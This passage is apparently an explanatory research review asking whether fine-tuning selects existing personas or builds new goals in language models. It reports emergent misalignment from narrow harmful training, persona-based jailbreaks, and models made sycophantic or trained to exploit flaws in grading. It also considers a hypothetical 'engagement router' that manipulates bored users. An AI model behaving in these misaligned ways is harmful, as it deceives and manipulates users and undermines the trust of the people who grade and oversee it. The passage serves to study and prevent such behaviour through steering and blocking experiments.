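Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant's position among the characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, with 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which these averages differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

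In all three models, the leading direction had fantastical or theatrical characters such as bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. When the models answered as themselves, their activations were very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation for a model's default answers minus the average for all the roles.

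Steering along the axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering away from the Assistant made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering. In Qwen and Llama, preventing the activations from falling below a typical level on the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

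Two tests suggest that the axis exists before post-training. In the first, Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's base model on answers written by the post-trained model, and the main directions of variation among the roles were nearly identical in the two models. In the second, they took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious or spiritual purpose.

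The base model did not supply the axis entirely by itself in either test. In the first, it processed another model's answers, and in the second, researchers added a direction from another model. Still, it would be odd for the same direction to make a base model write about therapists if post-training had built the axis from nothing. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters and that post-training later added associations such as being an AI.

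### Persona vectors during pretraining

Researchers can extract persona directions during pretraining, without using anything from a finished model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released intermediate versions. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

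A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers adapted the method of Chen and colleagues. They described a character called Alex who had a given trait, for example an intent to cause harm, and had the model continue a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. For each trait, they generated 100 continuations and extracted a vector. They then tested the vector on 20 other prompts by measuring how much steering with it raised the trait's score on a 0–100 scale.

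The first working persona vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have existed earlier, but the method needs coherent text that expresses the traits, which the model could not yet write. Steering towards evil reached its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus 8B, persona vectors already worked in the earliest version available, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

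Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared several ways of eliciting evil from a base model. Steering had a modest effect, typically raising the average score from about 2 to about 14 out of 100, and scores varied widely between answers.

They then added vectors from early in pretraining to the finished OLMo-3 assistant. These vectors still brought out their traits, though vectors from later in pretraining worked better. It is a little surprising that the earliest ones worked at all, because their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is far higher than one would expect from two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the directions clearly kept changing. The continuations used to extract them also changed, with harm done for pleasure becoming more common as pretraining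 went on.

The results for Apertus were similar except for the evil trait. Evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect when used to steer the finished assistant. A trait can therefore have a working direction early in pretraining that is of little use for controlling the final model.

OLMo-3's developers also released a version from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of steering towards impoliteness. Preference training then weakened the effects of steering towards evil and sycophancy, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses a trait without erasing the direction it inherited.

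This is the most direct evidence so far that directions for character traits exist before post-training, and it favours the selection account. But it concerns single traits, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open whether whole characters develop in the same way. Steering a finished assistant with a vector from before post-training also doesn't show that the assistant normally relies on that vector.

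### How post-training uses what it inherits

If post-training mostly adjusts existing traits, its effects on behaviour should be predictable from the base model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to play a particular person and choose between two answers. They then changed one of that person's attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log-odds of the first answer changed.

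Call this change x in the base model and y after post-training. If training scaled the effect of every attribute by the same factor, then y = gx for a single number g. This equation fit preference training well. In three models whose training stages could be separated, the best g left 22% to 31% of the error from assuming that training had no effect. For supervised fine-tuning, it left 63% to 97%. In OLMo-3, for instance, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of the person's gender shrank in all three kinds of task.

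Uneven changes are compatible with selection, because the mixture model allows traits to change by different factors. The effects also generally kept their direction. Across the seven pairs, multiplying the base model's effects by one number accounted for 64% to 79% of the total squared size of the effects after training. The rest could be uneven scaling, noise or new effects. A multiplier can't identify new effects, because any multiple of zero is zero. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore moderately support the selection account, but only for how models respond to descriptions of people.

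Post-training can also change how a model uses information without much changing the information itself. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what six base models and their post-trained versions represented with what they answered. Laubrock measured what the models represented with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's activations. Laubrock then scored both the probes and the answers on sensitivity, d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when judgments are systematically reversed.

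One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes did this well, with a typical d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to guessing or reversed, and post-training made them worse by 0.34 on average. On a second task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the probes were nearly perfect in every model. Several base models answered poorly on this task, but post-training corrected their answers.

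Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgments by swapping internal states between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In the two models with suitable intermediate versions, most of the change arose during supervised fine-tuning. From the middle layers on, swapping the states at the words after the text transferred the change, but swapping the states at the text itself did not. In another experiment, adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to 20,000 ordinary training conversations improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages and reversed them on chat messages. The probes on the texts themselves hardly changed.

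These tasks involve judgments rather than personas. The results favour the selection account's claim that representations mostly come from pretraining, but they also show that a small amount of training can connect an existing representation to behaviour in a new way. The construction account depends on such changes, so the November study does not favour either account on the question of goals.

### Features that only the finished model has

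Marks, Lindsey and Olah note in *The persona selection model* that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version too. To find what is new in the post-trained model, researchers need a tool that analyzes both models together, such as a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the base model, the feature appears to exist only in the post-trained model.

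Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and found that the standard version overstates how many features are new to the chat model. It labelled 3,176 of 73,728 features as exclusive to the chat model, but about two-thirds of these were also present in the base model. The standard training method penalises the length of each direction, which can push a weak direction to zero even though the base model uses it. A version without that penalty found 134 exclusive features (0.18%), only one of which was mislabelled.

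Many of the 134 are easy to interpret. Some respond to requests that the model should refuse, one to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own feelings and experiences. About 40% are active mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. None of the examples looks like a goal, but they include things that a chatbot needs and that most people in the pretraining text don't need.

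Minder and colleagues found no exclusive features when they used the same method to compare a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after prolonged further reinforcement learning. This is some evidence for the selection account, although the earlier version of the model had already been through some post-training.

A small set of new or altered features can account for much of what post-training does. Minder and colleagues took the roughly 1,600 features most specific to the chat model, about 2% of the total, and added them to the base model's activations partway through the network. They then ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over the first few words of a reply, this closed half the gap between the two models' predictions.

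The figure of 0.18% may also be too low, because the improved crosscoder can use only a limited number of active features and so favours those that help to describe both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. The crosscoder favours it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. When they removed this bias, the crosscoder reported more exclusive features but made more mistakes, and the number of genuinely exclusive features did not rise. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models as all its features combined. That part could contain new machinery that has gone undetected.

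The 0.18% figure could also be too high, because the method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. Minder and colleagues examined only the middle layer of fairly small models, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate for one model and one tool.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

Much of the evidence for persona directions comes from models fine-tuned on a single kind of data, such as bad medical advice. These models may make the effects of training look simpler than they are in a commercial assistant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, including six with emergent misalignment. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens.

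Even there, the difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When it was added to a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by talking about high-growth stocks. An AI agent that had these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

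The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, since all the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common and the model learns to predict it everywhere. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for chat assistants, whose training is much broader.

The warning also applies to the toxic persona. Its rise after fine-tuning on thousands of similar bad answers could be partly a constant shift of this sort, and the steering results don't show how prominent such a feature would be after ordinary post-training. The results for OLMo-3 and Apertus are less vulnerable to this problem because those vectors came from pretraining and the researchers tested them on assistants with broad post-training.

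### Old concepts and new goals

Together, these experiments make it likely that most of the directions researchers use to describe an assistant's character existed before post-training. This rules out a strong form of the construction account, in which post-training builds the Assistant's traits from scratch, but post-training could still create new objectives by combining existing concepts in new ways.

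In the case of the engagement router, a base model could learn to represent boredom, flattery and various personas from novels and internet forums, so a search of it would find a direction for each. Only the rule connecting them would be new, and neither an average of activations nor a list of features is designed to find such a rule. This possibility is more than theoretical, because in Laubrock's results the model had come to use old information in a new way.

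Sequencing the founders of the oxygen experiment would likewise have revealed both stretches of DNA behind the late recombination sweep, but not the combination that spread. To find a new combination in a fine-tuned language model, researchers would have to trace how the model's features affect one another and its behaviour, then check whether the base model already connected them that way.

A persona direction that existed before fine-tuning may also change during fine-tuning without causing the misbehaviour. Removing the toxic persona direction from a finished misaligned model suppresses the misbehaviour, so the direction does contribute at that stage. But it could have become important only after some other change had begun. Testing whether fine-tuning has to go through the direction requires experiments that block it during training.

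## Blocking, adding and transplanting persona directions

A persona direction may strengthen during fine-tuning because it is linked to something else that training favours, without causing the misbehaviour that follows. To test whether it is a cause, researchers can block the direction during training and see whether misalignment still develops, or add it to a model that has had no harmful training and see whether that model misbehaves.

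Two 2026 papers report both kinds of experiment on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. Both found that a persona direction can cause it. Drake and Eberstadt also found that fine-tuning sometimes does not use the persona when it has more freedom to change the weights.

### Controls for steering and blocking

To block a direction, researchers project it out of the activations. If h is the list of activations and u is a direction of length 1, they replace h with

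h − (h · u)u.

Blocking the direction u removes the component of the model's activation h along u and keeps the rest. For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Adding the direction replaces h with h + αu, where α sets the strength.

Any large disturbance to a model's activations can change what it writes, whatever the direction represents. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a random direction at the higher strengths shifted the targeted outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points. Researchers therefore repeat each intervention with random directions, matching the length when they add a direction and the number when they remove several. If the random directions have the same effect, the effect does not come from the persona.

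Beating a random direction is a fairly easy test to pass, though. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a Qwen model in which the direction for the intended task had an effect of 0.54 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.18 for a random direction. But three other meaningful directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. The random control showed that size alone didn't explain the effect, but not that the effect was specific to one direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a stricter control, which matches random directions by how much they disrupt answers to unrelated prompts. The chosen directions still had a much larger effect.

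### Blocking a persona during training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model answered a question under a neutral prompt, then processed its answer twice, once after a prompt describing the author as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the author as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations came from the description of the author.

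Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four strongest directions for each subject. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score about 0.0008. The directions were mostly distinct from those for writing style, with an overlap of 0.182.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA, which learns only a restricted change to the weights. He projected the persona directions out at three layers whenever the model processed text during training, then tested the model without this projection. The table also covers three related experiments.

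| Intervention | No intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block during training | 27.7% misaligned | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Block only while the trained model answers | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Add to the original model, at the highest dose that kept it coherent | 0% on a shorter test | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Remove from the weight updates during training | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not run |

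The blocked model gave no misaligned answers in 2,100 attempts, and its answers were more coherent than the unblocked model's. The result also held for training data about extreme sports. After a second pass through the training data, 0.02% of the blocked model's answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the block.

That second pass was worth running because milder methods have failed in this way. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for moving along a trait direction, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised features linked to misalignment, and the misalignment returned on the second pass. A penalty only discourages training from using the direction, whereas projection removes it completely at the chosen layers.

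When the direction was added to the original model, misalignment rose steeply with the dose, which Nadaf measured as a percentage of the activations' typical length. A dose of 20% made 5.6% of answers misaligned, 25% made 19.8% misaligned, and 30% made 45.4% misaligned, a higher rate than in the fine-tuned model. At 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent.

Blocking the directions only while the fine-tuned model answered removed about a third of the misalignment. The finished model may also express its misalignment in ways that don't depend on these directions, or blocking may be weaker at that stage. The data fit both explanations. Either way, the directions matter more while the misalignment is forming than afterwards. A test on finished models alone, such as the one that identified the toxic persona in GPT-4o, would not have revealed this difference.

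Removing the persona directions from the activations prevented the misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates had no effect, which makes the last row of the table look contradictory. One possible explanation is that a weight change in some other direction can still push the activations along the persona directions after later layers process it. Nadaf gives roughly this explanation, in which the activations show which persona the model is using, while the weight changes that bring it out are spread across other directions. The two sets of experiments are not perfectly comparable, because the weight experiments trained only two types of weight matrix and the activation experiments trained seven.

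### What the block may have destroyed

The fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to give reckless financial advice. The model did so in 90.2% of its scored answers to financial questions without the block, and in none with it. Nadaf had decided in advance that a drop of more than five percentage points would count as a failure.

So the experiment doesn't show that training can teach the narrow behaviour without the broad one. It may not even show that the block removed misalignment in particular. If the model had lost the ability to represent any bad character, it would also have failed to learn from a bad financial adviser, and Nadaf did not test whether the blocked model could still play a villain on request. Because both behaviours were scored on the same alignment scale, anything that raised alignment everywhere would also have made the narrow behaviour disappear.

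All the results come from one model that was already instruction-tuned, so the persona directions may not come from pretraining. They overlap considerably with the direction for the model's Assistant character (a cosine of 0.565, where 1 means the same direction), although removing that overlap did not weaken the block. The random control used only one set of directions, which probably carried much less of the model's normal activity than the persona directions did. A fairer control would also match them on that.

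### The first step and the finished models

If training examples work as evidence about their author, insecure code should point the model towards misalignment from the start, and it should do so less when the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class. Nadaf tested this on the very first training step. For each of 195 prompts unrelated to code, the measure was

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer),

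with both answers written in advance. A rise in M means that the misaligned answer has become relatively more likely. From the gradients, one can calculate how much the first update would raise M without doing any training.

In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first step on insecure code raised M more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But the difference was only about 7% of the rise they shared, and a first step on harmless chat would have raised M even more than insecure code did. Apparent motive therefore has a detectable effect from the start, as selection predicts, but a much larger effect is unrelated to motive. The first-step calculation also predicted fairly well which prompts would shift most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. It was nearly as accurate when the prediction used one dataset and the training used the other, so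 it mostly identifies prompts that are easy to shift.

The models' answers didn't show the effect of motive. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers from the insecure-code models were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% from the educational ones. Usually the insecure-code models give more misaligned answers, and that gap is one of the main reasons for thinking that fine-tuning works by inference about a character. The rates are low and the model may be too small to show the gap, but Nadaf's case on this point rests on probabilities rather than behaviour.

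The agreement between separately trained models is stronger evidence. Three published models were fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They scored 0.90 on an index of how far fine-tuning had moved their activations in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Training on financial advice also raised M on medical questions, and vice versa. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a similar overlap in attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Three of the five head locations ranked highest for misalignment recurred in every fine-tuned model.

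These parallel changes resemble the shared sweeps in the oxygen experiment, where populations with the same founders changed in the same way. But the three models started with identical weights, which weakens the comparison. If one new mechanism was especially easy to build from those weights, training could have built it in all three.

### Transplanting a direction into another model

Drake and Eberstadt worked mainly with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, both base and instruction-tuned. They computed their persona direction from models that fine-tuning on insecure code had already misaligned, subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Because the fine-tuning itself could have created this direction, they transplanted it into a model that had never had that fine-tuning and shared only pretraining with the source.

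Over three repeats, the transplanted direction made 2.83% of the recipient's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same length. These figures exclude a fourth repeat, whose source model had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to calculate a direction. The effect is small, but it appeared on all eight test questions and on 20 questions not used to find the direction. On those 20 questions, 6.3% of answers were misaligned with the transplanted direction, 3.4% with a random one and 3.8% with neither.

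One of the recipients was the raw base model, which had no post-training. It still gave misaligned answers when the direction was added, so the mechanism that responds to the direction must come from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt claim only that the persona predates post-training, because recent pretraining text can include writing by earlier assistants.

Drake and Eberstadt also built an evil persona vector from an instruction-tuned model that they had not fine-tuned further. It caused misalignment in all three models they tried, and the rate reached 11.5% in the model it was built from. At the same strength, the direction from the misaligned models produced no misaligned answers in that model on the usual eight questions. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but did not test, that this direction includes components specific to the insecure-code fine-tuning. If they are right, fine-tuning added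 something new to the existing persona.

The blocking results were also mixed. In a model misaligned by bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction while it answered cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing the independently built evil vector didn't reduce misalignment either. A direction known to predate the fine-tuning can therefore be enough to cause misalignment even if a particular misaligned model doesn't rely on it.

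### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

The most surprising result in Drake and Eberstadt is that training on the same insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned with LoRA but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Misalignment appeared in four of five LoRA repeats, and the rate after full fine-tuning never exceeded 0.75%.

The results count against several simpler explanations for the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model answered most questions in code, even those unrelated to programming, which left few ordinary answers that could be misaligned. But a gentler version of the training produced 429 coherent prose answers, and only 1.6% of them were misaligned. Full fine-tuning also hadn't simply trained the model for longer, since it ended with a worse fit to the training data than LoRA did. The difference remained when Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA with the same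 software and learning rate as full fine-tuning.

They explain it by the capacity of the fine-tune, meaning how freely it can reshape the network. Writing insecure code without becoming malicious in general requires new, dedicated machinery. A low-rank update has little capacity to build this, and the model already has a malicious persona that is somewhat inclined to write insecure code, so strengthening that persona is the easiest way to reduce the loss. An update with more capacity can build the machinery, which makes the persona redundant.

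Several measurements fit this. At one learning rate, raising the rank of the LoRA update from 1 to 64 lowered the share of misaligned answers from 10.4% to 1.3%, while insecure code became more common. Pushing the activations towards the persona reduced the loss on insecure code before training but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. Checks during full fine-tuning found no early phase of misalignment that later training covered up. The model wrote more insecure code within a few dozen steps, but no more than 0.75% of its answers were misaligned at any checkpoint.

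The evidence for the role of capacity itself is less clear. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 update learned nothing and caused no misalignment, while the rank-64 update made 5.1% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt therefore treat rank and the amount of training as a combined dose. Pushing the model towards the persona also reduced the loss on secure code, by about 70% as much as on insecure code. Much of the supposed shortcut therefore has little to do with malice. In the same experiments on versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code caused hardly any misalignment at any rank.

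### Why bad advice behaves differently

Training on openly bad medical advice can misalign a model even with full fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, about 22% of answers became misaligned with full fine-tuning, compared with 25% to 28% with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the natural solution to this task is already close to general misalignment, so a model that fits the advice becomes generally misaligned whatever its capacity. They suggest that the natural solution for insecure code is further from general misalignment.

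The difference isn't only due to medical advice looking more harmful. The researchers had the explicitness of the harm in each of four datasets rated separately, and compared these ratings with the results of full fine-tuning. They also measured how strongly the trained model's loss still depended on the persona direction.

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Dependence on the persona | Misaligned answers |
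|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the four datasets by dependence on the persona puts them in the right order, while ranking them by explicitness of harm does not. But four items have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into a given order by luck, and the dependence was measured after training, so it could be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. Drake and Eberstadt tried to measure distance directly, but their measure barely separated medical advice from code.

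That makes the account flexible. Training on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o far more than it does Qwen. But if OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes all the weights, as Costa and Vicente state, the account would predict little effect in GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt reply that code may lie closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. In Gemma-2-27B, by contrast, the narrow training roughly doubled the rate of insecure code but produced little or no broad misalignment.

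The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may also be specific to insecure code. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned smaller models from four families on harmful advice and tracked their activations along seven trait directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. The two methods moved the models in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. On insecure code, full fine-tuning left the larger Qwen model further from the persona than LoRA did. This is consistent with the capacity account, under which the methods should differ only when the task is far from general misalignment.

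### When pushing away from the persona backfires

Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from the persona during training increased misalignment, although it should have the opposite effect if the persona causes misalignment. They used full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, subtracting the persona direction from the activations at every step and stopping the subtraction before the test. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in the larger one, and it rose in all three repeats at each size. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left misalignment at or below its normal level.

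A simple example suggests why. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of 2 along the persona direction, and the researchers subtract 5 during training. Training must then adjust the weights to produce 7. When the researchers stop subtracting, the activation is 7 instead of the 2 that ordinary training would have produced. Adding the direction during training should have the opposite effect, because the weights need to change less, and Chen and colleagues use this method to prevent unwanted traits.

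Projection avoids the problem because it sets the activation along the persona direction to zero whatever the weights produce, so training doesn't reward producing more. This is probably why blocking a direction and steering away from it can have opposite results even though they sound like the same treatment.

Steering towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code had no lasting effect. The larger model ended with 0.5% of its answers misaligned, the same as without steering. If the effects of steering and training simply add, the rate should have fallen, but it was already so low without steering that there was little room for it to fall.

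### Comparing the blocking experiments

Both 2026 papers build on concept-ablation fine-tuning, a method Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. They compared a model with its misaligned version, used interpretability tools to find directions that had changed, and projected out the ones they judged undesirable during a new round of fine-tuning. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, this cut misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model. Nadaf notes that when Casademunt and colleagues blocked the most prominent directions without interpreting them, the model lost the intended skill along with the misalignment.

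Their method can find the directions only once a misaligned model exists. Nadaf extracted them before there was one, which makes the experiment a better test of whether the persona was already there. Drake and Eberstadt used a single direction taken from misaligned models.

| | Nadaf | Drake and Eberstadt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Source of the directions | Prompts about the author, before harmful training | Answers from misaligned models |
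| Training in the blocking test | LoRA on risky financial advice | LoRA on insecure code |
| Misalignment without the block | 27.7% | 4.8–5.5% |
| Misalignment with the block | 0.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
| Narrow behaviour with the block | Lost | Mostly kept |

The papers agree that blocking persona directions during LoRA training prevents most or all of the misalignment, and that blocking random directions does not. The last row may differ because of the data. A malicious or careless character would give reckless financial advice, so a model without access to such characters has trouble learning to give it, but it can still learn to write insecure code as a technique.

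The papers disagree about whether there is one persona. Nadaf found that training on different subjects moved models in almost the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27 between the persona directions for code, medicine, finance and sports, after correcting for the network's activations varying much more along some directions than others. The correction lowered the cosine between finance and sports from 0.57 to 0.04, so it probably explains some of the disagreement. The papers also differ in that Nadaf measured how fine-tuning moved a model overall, while Drake and Eberstadt measured what separated a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Drake and Eberstadt's evidence suggests that fine-tuning draws on a family of loosely related bad characters, which would make it harder to predict which directions to block.

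*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers can't yet test the rival explanations of emergent misalignment against each other because studies use different models, data and measurements. Running both blocking methods on the same model with both kinds of data would settle several of these questions.

### Selection under some conditions

If Drake and Eberstadt are right, whether fine-tuning selects or constructs depends on how restricted the update is. With the same model and dataset, a restricted, low-rank update selected an existing persona, while an unrestricted one built something else. A low-rank update limits the new machinery that training can add, much as a population with few useful new mutations adapts mainly through the variants it already has.

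However, full fine-tuning built a way of writing insecure code, which is a skill, and both accounts allow fine-tuning to add skills. Nobody tested whether the model would keep trying to get vulnerabilities into a program if its usual method stopped working, as a system with that objective would. The experiment does weaken one argument for the selection account, that training will reuse a suitable persona whenever one is available. One was available here, and training with enough capacity did not use it.

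## How fast fine-tuning works and how little it needs

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with a few dozen examples, or by adjusting a handful of numbers. Supporters of the selection account often argue that such a small change couldn't contain a new character or goal, so the model must already have had it. This argument assumes that anything new would take a lot of information to specify. That is plausible for an ability such as arithmetic, but a new goal might need only a short rule connecting things the model already represents.

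### How few weights are enough

According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA, the most restricted kind of low-rank update. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. If a weight matrix W turns the activations x into Wx, a rank-1 update changes the result to

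Wx + b(a · x),

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The update measures how far the activations lie along the direction a and adds that much of the direction b. This model's activations contain 5,120 numbers. For a square matrix of that width, a and b have 10,240 numbers between them, compared with about 26 million in the matrix itself. But at 16 bits each, those 10,240 numbers take up 20 kilobytes, enough to store several pages of text. A rank-1 update is therefore very restricted in form but can still hold a fair amount of information.

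*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used far smaller updates. Its method, TinyLoRA, trains a few numbers that recombine the strongest directions already in each weight matrix. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the size of 26 letters of text. That is too little text to explain arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must lie in the 7.6 billion weights that training left unchanged.

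Some of that improvement may only be in how the model presents its answers. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues give the model's accuracy on the same test before fine-tuning as 88.2%, a figure from earlier work with a different set-up. Over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than this test, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%.

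The result also depends on the model. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), TinyLoRA with four or fewer trained parameters changed the accuracy of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by at most 1.9 percentage points on the main tasks. Ordinary LoRA added only 2.4 and 2.1 points for the DeepSeek model. We would expect this if a tiny update can only bring out what pretraining has supplied.

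*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for weights chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred randomly chosen weights seem too few to hold a complex new skill.

Supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning with tiny updates. With 120 trained numbers, Qwen reached 84% on the school problems, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to learn everything in a demonstration, including irrelevant details of wording, whereas a right-or-wrong score supplies at most one bit per attempt. On that reasoning, a million attempts supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is far less than a model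 learns in pretraining, but more than enough for a short new rule.

### A small update can make a new connection

Such a rule could be as small as a rank-1 update. Suppose that, in the formula for the update, a is a direction that tracks how bored the user is and b is a direction that brings out a livelier persona. The update would then make the model livelier whenever the user seemed bored. Pretraining would have supplied both directions, but the connection between them would be new. This example is hypothetical, and no experiment described here has found such an update.

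A single connection of this kind would be a crude version of the engagement router. Unless the update could draw on the model's existing planning, the result would be a habit rather than an objective, because finding another way to hold the user's attention would take more than one connection.

A small update is therefore good evidence against large new mechanisms but weak evidence against new connections between old ones. It also matters whether researchers restricted the update. Even if a behaviour can develop when researchers train only 13 parameters, full fine-tuning might produce it differently. Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is one reason to think so.

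### How few examples are enough

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues argued that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples are enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Rao and colleagues cite later work that supports this view, which found that safety training mostly affected the first few words of a reply.

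Later researchers have sometimes needed even less data. Morris and colleagues cite a case in which reinforcement learning on a single example improved reasoning. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 20 examples, repeated ten times, to make models sycophantic, and about 1,000 examples, repeated five times, to make them exploit flaws in how their work was graded. These are the amounts the researchers chose, not the minimum needed, so they don't show that sycophancy was 50 times easier to learn.

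A few examples can be enough because one example can rule out many possible characters. If a model has 1,000 equally likely characters to select from and only one would have given a particular answer, that answer identifies the character and supplies log₂(1,000), or about ten, bits of information. The model doesn't need to learn anything else about the character from the example, because it can already predict how that character behaves.

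### When models acquire their values

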